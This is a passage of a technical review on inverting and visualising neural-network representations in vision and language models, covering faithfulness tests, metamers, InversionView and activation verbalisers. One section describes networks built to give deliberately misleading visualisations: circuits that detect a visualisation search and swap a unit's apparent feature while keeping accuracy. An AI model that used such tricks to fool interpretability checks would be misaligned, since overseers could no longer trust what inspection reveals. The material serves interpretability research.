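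For the test, the researchers generated images from the representations of ImageNet's validation photographs, then re-encoded the generated images. They ranked all 50,000 validation photographs by their distance from each new representation. A rank of 1 means the closest photograph was the one whose representation was used to generate the image. The average rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, and 5.65 for a network trained with labels.

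The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a worse match. Training with labels draws the representations of a category together, and each ImageNet category has 50 validation photographs, so a small error can put several of them ahead of the right one. Adversarial images would probably do well in this test too, since many of Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries were closer to the guide than any real image.

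### Changing one part at a time

A more informative approach is to keep the inversion method the same and change the network. Bordes and colleagues inverted a dog photograph and a satellite image of the Earth using an untrained ResNet-50, one trained with labels and one trained by the self-supervised method DINO. The results suggested that self-supervised networks kept more detail about the background than the network trained with labels, which largely discarded it. When they used an untrained image-generating network as a weaker prior, the images were poorer and this difference was harder to see.

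The untrained ResNet-50 is an important baseline because random weights can still pass on information about a picture. Detail in an inversion therefore need not reflect anything the network learned. But the only evidence for this baseline is example images, and the rank test doesn't include it, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of an inversion depends on training.

Bordes and colleagues also used repeated draws to compare two stages of self-supervised networks. These networks are usually trained with a final part, called the projector, which researchers then remove. Images generated from the projector's output varied much more than images generated from the layer before it, which suggests that the projector discards information. A separate test on four networks supports this. Simple linear classifiers were about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's output than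 on the earlier layer's. This test doesn't use the diffusion model, so the prior can't explain its result.

Details that stay the same between draws may still come from the prior, like the green grass in the earlier lawn example. One can check by altering the photograph and seeing whether the inversion changes with it. Bordes and colleagues changed a photograph's colours, made it grey, zoomed in and out, and shifted it vertically. The generated images followed the changes in object size, background colours, and colour or greyness, but not the vertical shifts. A generator that only preferred colour photographs would not have produced grey ones, so the representation must have retained whether the photograph was in colour or grey.

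Changing the generator tests the prior more directly. An RCDM trained on ImageNet had difficulty reconstructing maps of street scenes from DINO's representation. In these maps, flat colours mark roads, cars and other objects. A new RCDM trained on such maps reconstructed them almost exactly from the same representation. The network had therefore kept the layout, but the original generator was unable to draw it.

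RCDM can also reveal a real loss of information. Bordes and colleagues trained a self-supervised network using crops of photographs, without the usual colour changes. A linear classifier on its representation was 95% accurate on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. Inversions of a guitar picture reproduced its colours but not the guitar's shape, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on colour and texture.

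### When the original image is adversarial

A prior can keep the inverted image natural, but the image that supplies the target may itself be adversarial. Bordes and colleagues tested this by adding a linear classifier to each of several networks and using FGSM to perturb a dog photograph towards the label "lion". With the supervised network, RCDM generated a lion even when the perturbation was too small to see. With the self-supervised networks, it kept generating dogs, sometimes of another breed, until the perturbation became visible.

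The lion in the inversion helps explain why the network misclassified the dog, because it shows that the attack changed the representation as well as the final label. But someone who saw only the inversion couldn't tell whether the original was a lion or an attacked dog.

The generated picture may also exaggerate how much the attack changed the representation. RCDM was trained only on representations of unaltered photographs, and the representation of an attacked image may be unlike any of them. Sabour and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples often have such unusual representations. RCDM might generate a typical lion from a representation that is only partly lion-like. Re-encoding the generated lions would help detect this, but the published rank test covers only unaltered photographs.

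The apparent robustness of the self-supervised networks is less certain, because the evidence is a small set of examples and FGSM takes only one step. PGD or a feature adversary might change these networks' representations with a much smaller perturbation.

### Comparing activations in other layers

Re-encoding usually checks only the target layer, and an image can produce the right activations there while activating earlier layers differently from natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this for activation maximisation on Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to generate ten images for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories. At each layer, they compared the activations with those for photographs that the network classified correctly.

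They measured similarity, s, by rank correlation and rescaled it to

( s(generated, same category) − s(different categories) ) / ( s(same category) − s(different categories) )

Here "generated, same category" compares generated images with photographs, and the other terms compare photographs with each other. A score of 1 means a generated cat is as similar to photographs of cats as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means the generated cat is no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of something else is.

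The scores were close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might not matter, since these layers respond to simple details, but the scores were also low in the middle layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories to check whether the generated images scored low merely because they were unfamiliar. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar category were still much more similar to each other than the generated images were to ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar subjects therefore don't explain the low scores.

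The researchers did not apply this test to feature inversion, but it could be used in the layers before the target. In a network where each layer uses only the previous one's output, an exact match at the target layer guarantees a match in every later layer. A feature adversary might fail the test in the earlier layers, where its activations still resemble the source's. But the comparison must use photographs similar to the guide, because the source is a natural image too. A method such as *VITAL* may do well partly because it already makes the activations in earlier layers resemble those of real images.

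Even an image that passes the test can mislead. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and that a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. A strong natural-image prior makes this mistake more likely.

### Deliberately misleading networks

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that give false visualisations on purpose. In one example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier has an output, E, of 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during a visualisation search. A new unit, A, combines them:

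A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0)

The constant k is large enough to reduce one of the two terms to zero. A equals F for photographs, so it responds to feathers, but it equals D during a search, which therefore produces a doughnut. The added classifier correctly classified 99.49% of test images. Using such circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

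Another method needs no classifier, because visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. It adds units that stay at zero for all photographs and become active only at the higher levels that visualisations reach. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made all 512 units give nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. It also worked on a robust ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.8%. A robust network that produces clear images may therefore still have been tampered with.

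Both methods exploit differences between photographs and the images a search produces. RCDM learns only from photographs and doesn't search through the network, so these circuits should have little effect on it, and it would probably not reveal that they exist.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer little about a unit's behaviour elsewhere from knowing where its activation is highest and lowest. For example, two functions can both rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, but at an input of 0.5 one may still be at 0 while the other has already reached 1. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often the extremes are misleading in trained networks. It does show why a single generated image can't describe a unit's response to every other input.

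### Human recognition

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues asked people to judge inversions made without a prior. They started each image from noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to match a photograph's activations at one stage of a network. They kept an image only if the network gave it the photograph's label and if, by three measures, its activations matched the photograph's more closely than those of random pairs of images matched each other.

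The originals were 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and chairs. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised 89% of unaltered photographs, and the online participants did about as well or better.

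Recognition depended strongly on the stage and on how the network had been trained:

| Type of network | Recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usually good at early stages, then falling to near chance at the latest stages |
| Self-supervised | Sometimes better than ordinary networks at middle stages, but approaching chance at the end |
| Adversarially trained | Better than ordinary networks at late stages, but still well below photographs |
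| AlexNet with less aliasing | Much better at middle stages, with little improvement at the end |

The first row covers ten networks, five of which were trained on larger data sets. Aliasing occurs when downsampling turns fine patterns into false coarse ones. The modified AlexNet filters out fine patterns before downsampling. Training on random noise did not give the same improvement as adversarial training.

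More robustness didn't reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Across all the vision networks in the main experiments, robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.73, but most of the correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

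Feather and colleagues measured the effect of a prior directly by repeating the search on an ordinary AlexNet with the penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. People recognised more of the images, and since the network and the targets were the same, the improvement came from the prior. The images were still less recognisable than those made without penalties from an adversarially trained network. The penalties also tended to weaken the match with the target. At AlexNet's first stage, only 2 of 400 images made with the strongest smoothness penalty met the criteria for a successful match.

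Human recognition is a useful test of a network only when the search has no strong prior. A generator trained on photographs can produce a recognisable picture from a very poor representation, as the vehicles made from a parrot show. Even without a prior, a network can pass this test without recognising anything. If it copied every pixel, the only preimage would be the original photograph, which people could recognise.

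Testing images on other networks can be an easier check than testing them on people, since other networks tend to fail to recognize the same metamers that people fail to recognize. FeatInv's images kept their labels well on other classifiers, but this may be partly due to its diffusion model.

### Tracing the original computation

Shu uses *source-grounded inversion* instead of searching for a matching input. This method keeps the original photograph and traces the selected feature back through the computation that produced it, one block of layers at a time.

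Let h be a block's output and J its Jacobian at the original photograph, which gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. Backpropagation computes Jᵀh, but this describes sensitivity and is not an estimate of the block's input. The method therefore multiplies it by a matrix G, which Shu fitted on 4,096 other photographs to predict the block's actual input activations:

y₀ = G · Jᵀh / C

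where C is the number of output channels. Next, the program computes Jy₀, the output that this estimate would produce in a linear approximation. It uses the remaining error and another fitted matrix, D, to correct the estimate:

y = y₀ + D · Jᵀ(h − Jy₀)

The program treats the result as the output of the preceding block and repeats the calculation until it reaches the pixels. For images, the method uses separate matrices for different spatial frequencies.

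In the original two-variable example, x₂ is always zero, J is (1, 10) and C is 1. For a target of 1, backpropagation gives (1, 10). A matrix fitted to the data turns this into (1, 0), the natural preimage. The fitting data therefore act partly as a prior. On ResNet18, the output of plain backpropagation had a cosine similarity of 0.0002 to the original photograph. Using G raised this to 0.90, and adding D raised it to 0.94.

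As a first control, Shu replaced the target representation with zeros. The output was exactly zero, because the method only multiplies and adds signals derived from the target. This rules out a fixed picture that appears whatever the target is, but the fitted matrices can still determine the form of a nonzero signal.

In the swapped-source control, Shu combined the target representation of photograph A with the Jacobians from photograph B. On ResNet18, the result had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. When the representation and Jacobians came from the same photograph, the result's similarity to that photograph was about as high as the similarity to B, so swapping the target had almost no effect on how closely the result resembled the photograph that supplied the Jacobians.

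Shu concludes that the selected feature and the source's local computation jointly determine the image. The feature has some influence, since selecting different channels of ResNet18 gave images with an average similarity of only 0.50 to each other. But the swap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the full representation retained, because the Jacobians depend on which units are active at each position, and that pattern can reveal much of the source photograph. An inverted image may therefore closely resemble the original because of the Jacobians instead of the target.

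In another test, Shu replaced the channels that most supported a prediction with their average values. This reduced the prediction's lead more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels, in all 48 combinations of network, layer and number of channels. The result is good evidence that the selected channels mattered, but it doesn't show whether their inverted images were accurate.

Source-grounded inversion also can't do some of what feature inversion was originally meant to do. It can't show which different inputs a network treats alike, because it follows the computation for one known photograph. It also can't test what an attacker could recover from a representation alone. But it is fast once someone has fitted the matrices for a network. In Shu's comparison, it took about 0.14 seconds per image, while the search took 24 seconds.

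### Evidence for each kind of faithfulness

Re-encoding is enough to support a claim that an inversion is *faithful to the target*. The researcher should report the remaining distance and compare it with the distances between natural images, since an inversion can rank well and still match poorly if the nearest photographs are far apart.

To support a claim that an inverted image is *faithful to the network*, a researcher also needs to run the search from several starting points, first without an explicit prior and then with different priors. Details that appear in all the results are more likely to come from the network. If the claim is about what the network learned, the researcher should also invert an untrained network of the same design. Comparing the results with natural activations matters less here, because a network's response to unnatural inputs is part of its behaviour.

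A claim that an inverted image is *faithful to natural data* needs the most evidence. The image should match the target representation and produce activations in earlier layers like those of similar photographs. Repeated draws using the representation should agree on the relevant detail more often than draws from the generator alone. Changing that detail in the original photograph should also change the inversion.

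Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it. The final test should therefore use real photographs. For example, if inversions suggest that a layer ignores backgrounds, a researcher can change the backgrounds of photographs and measure how much the layer's representations change.

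## Does the same problem arise in language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 model used in several of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token can't be changed slightly, so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, and a reader can usually see it. Text therefore has no exact counterpart to the faint pattern that made GoogLeNet label a panda "gibbon".

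A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. In the smallest GPT-2, an embedding has 768 numbers. A gradient search can adjust these as freely as it adjusts pixels, but almost none of the points it can reach are embeddings of actual tokens. No text could produce such an input, so it lies outside the data more clearly than any altered photograph does. A program can detect this exactly by comparing the point with the 50,257 valid embeddings. Most sequences of valid tokens are also not something a person might write, but this is harder to detect.

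### Searching over embeddings

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, inverted GPT-2's last layer in this way. They gave the program the layer's output at all ten positions of a short text. Each output depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it, so the program could work from left to right. At each position, it used gradient descent to adjust an embedding until the output nearly matched the target. It then ran the real tokens nearest to that embedding through the network, closest first, and kept the first one that reproduced the target. If none did, it kept the nearest token.

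Some of the adjusted embeddings matched the target but led to the wrong token, much as an adversarial preimage matches its target but looks like something else. Running the chosen token through the network exposed these errors. The total error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ when the program recovered a text perfectly, but was about ten orders of magnitude higher by the end of the text when it chose a wrong token. This check is stronger evidence here than it is for images, because the program tests only real tokens, which it can't adjust.

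With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the program recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many steps, it recovered 97.5%. It failed mostly on very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. The success rate may be high partly because 768 target numbers constrain only 768 adjustable ones. CLIP's image encoder has far fewer outputs than inputs, which leaves most directions in the input unconstrained.

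### Can two texts share a representation?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost surely have different representations at the last token. The squared distance between two texts' representations is a *real-analytic* function of the network's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two texts different representations. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and the proof shows that gradient descent almost surely doesn't move them into it.

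Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of several models and found no two texts with the same representation. Their search program, SIPIT, reconstructs a text one position at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the target representation at that position. It recovered all 100 test texts from GPT-2, including ten random strings of tokens.

The proof treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, the last representation has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they have at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations, which is fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token texts. Some of these texts must therefore share a representation, though such a pair may never be found.

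The theorem also covers only exact matches between real texts. Feature adversaries match their targets approximately, so the theorem doesn't rule out similar adversaries in language models. It doesn't cover embeddings that don't correspond to any token, either.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Onoo and colleagues define an input's *readout representation* as the set of all representations from which a given method recovers that input, whatever produced them. Their tests with random noise measured how far this set extends, which in VGG19's lower and middle layers was a correlation distance of about 0.7. To reach a distance of c, the variance of the noise must be

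1/(1 − c)² − 1

times the representation's own variance. For c = 0.7 this is about 10, so the noise was roughly three times as strong as the signal.

The researchers tested language models on 64 web texts of up to 256 tokens. At each position, their program adjusted weights over the whole vocabulary, fed the network the corresponding blend of embeddings, and finally kept the token with the highest weight. It recovered the text almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m at distances of up to 0.7. Recovery from GPT-2 and some other OPT models tolerated less noise but was still well above chance. Neither representation size nor vocabulary size explained the differences.

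When inverting one text from BERT, the program made no token errors at the first layer tested with a noise distance of 0.4, but got 57% of the tokens wrong at 0.8. At the deepest layer tested, it got 15% wrong even without noise, turning a "black yeti" into a "white yeti" and "Get ready" into "psy ready". The error rate there was 6% at a distance of 0.2, so some of the mistakes made without noise must have come from the search and not from lost information. At 0.8, the result was a string of unrelated word fragments. It isn't necessarily an adversarial preimage, because such a noisy target may not correspond to any text.

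Adversarial attacks can succeed despite this tolerance of noise. Random noise affects each number in the representation independently, so an inversion can average much of it out. VGG19's first layer has about 21 numbers for each colour value. If these were 21 noisy copies, averaging them would reduce the noise from about 3.2 times the signal to 0.7 times. The image generator removes some of the remaining noise. Without any network, the generator could recover photographs from noisy pixels at a distance of up to 0.32.

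An attacker's noise enters at the input and pushes the representation in a chosen direction. A feature adversary's representation ends up close to the guide's, so a wide margin around the source's representation gives no protection. Onoo and colleagues didn't test noise chosen to do the most damage to a representation. SIPIT's guarantee covers such noise only if the error is less than half the distance between the representations of the two closest candidate tokens. That margin can be very small, since the closest two texts tested in Llama-3.1-8B's first layer were only 0.001 apart.

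### InversionView

If every text has its own representation, then each representation in principle contains the whole text, however faintly. Recovering the text therefore doesn't reveal which parts of it have a strong effect. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look instead for all the inputs that a network represents in nearly the same way. For an activation z, they define the *ε-preimage* as

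{ x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here X is the set of valid inputs, f computes the activation from the input, D is a distance, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. This ε limits the difference between activations, whereas an attacker's ε limits the change to the input. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the valid inputs, run many of them through the network and record the activations.
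2. Train a second network, the decoder, to reproduce each input from its activation.
3. Give the decoder the activation of interest and draw many samples, adding randomness so that they vary.
4. Run every sample through the original network and separate those within ε from the rest.
5. Look for what the samples within ε have in common, then test that reading by changing activations.

In one example, a small network counts how many times a target letter, given after a bar, occurs before it. For "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", the correct answer is 8. Huang and colleagues examined a string in which the target letter, "g", occurred three times. Using a threshold of 0.1, they first inverted the activation at the target letter, partway through the first layer. All the samples had "g" as the target, but it occurred four times in some of them. By the end of that layer, only strings with a count of three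 were within the threshold. In the second layer, they inverted the activation at the colon, where the network gives its answer. The count was still three, but the target could now be "c", "m" or another letter, so the information about which letter was counted had largely been lost.

To check this, they replaced activations with those from a string that differed by one letter. Replacing either of the two activations on the proposed path accounted for the whole change in the network's answer.

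The set X serves the same purpose as a natural-image prior. In the two-variable example, the valid inputs all have x₂ = 0, and the target is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the ε-preimage contains every valid input with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1, which correctly suggests that the representation records x₁. The adversarial preimage (0.0099, 0.099) matches the target perfectly but is excluded because it isn't a valid input. As with other priors, the interpretation holds only for the kind of input in X. The letter-counting results, for instance, don't show how the network would respond to a string without a bar.

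What an activation seems to record also depends on the threshold. In a network that adds three-digit numbers, one activation seemed to record at the strictest threshold that the hundreds digits were 5 and 7, in that order. With a looser threshold, the order no longer mattered, and with a still looser one, only the 5 remained. Looking only at the closest samples can also be misleading. They made another activation appear to store the first two digits of a number, but it never differed by more than 0.0184 between any two inputs, and replacing it with its average had almost no effect on the answers.

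If the decoder misses some kinds of matching input, the activation will seem to contain more information than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for this in the addition network by calculating the decoder's probability for all 810,000 possible inputs, using eight activations, and found no kinds of matching input that it missed. The same check can't be done for ordinary text because nobody can list every possible input.

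An unexpected sample can also reveal a real mistake by the model. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the samples for one activation were all related to Canada except "U of York", an abbreviation for an English university. The model did place "U of York" in Canada, with Toronto among its most likely continuations. Limiting the set X to full names would have hidden this mistake.

### Describing activations in words

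Another approach is to have a second language model, the *verbaliser*, describe an activation or answer questions about it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the answers contain anything beyond the input text and the verbaliser's own knowledge. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a verbaliser that usually needs no special training, and LIT, which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

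The first test used questions about facts such as a country's currency, and the target and the verbaliser were copies of the same model. With Llama, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. A copy given the input text and the question, but no activations, was also right 64% of the time. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's in most of the six categories. Testing on these facts therefore can't show whether a verbaliser reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

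For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people and left the verbaliser without this knowledge. In one version, attributes such as nationality fitted the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third, they also made up the names and attributes themselves. The accuracies for country of origin were:

| Method | Attributes fit the names | Shuffled | Made up |
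|---|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |

LIT did well only when the country could be guessed from the name. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser contained information about the made-up people, so the target had none to pass on. LIT still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses may explain the lowest scores.

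The zeros in the table are less conclusive, because the activations may not have contained the answers in a readable form. On a larger set of made-up people, a simple classifier trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The main tests also used only the first 15 layers, and the model may retrieve some facts in later layers.

A verbaliser can thus add facts from its own training, just as an image generator can add its own details, so fluent answers and sharp images are weak evidence of where their content came from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by first reconstructing the source text and then having a separate model answer from it. A person can inspect the reconstructed text, but it doesn't reveal what the target model knows beyond its input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) addresses that gap by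 testing verbalisers on questions whose answers aren't in the input text.

Natural language autoencoders, the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, add a form of re-encoding, since a second network has to rebuild the activation from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The researchers asked this model about hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

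The descriptions therefore contained something useful that was missing from the model's own answers about the text. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model and was then trained further, so it could have produced some of the answers on its own. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs to which the target and the verbaliser respond differently. If the verbaliser's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the target's activations, the new answer probably comes from those activations.
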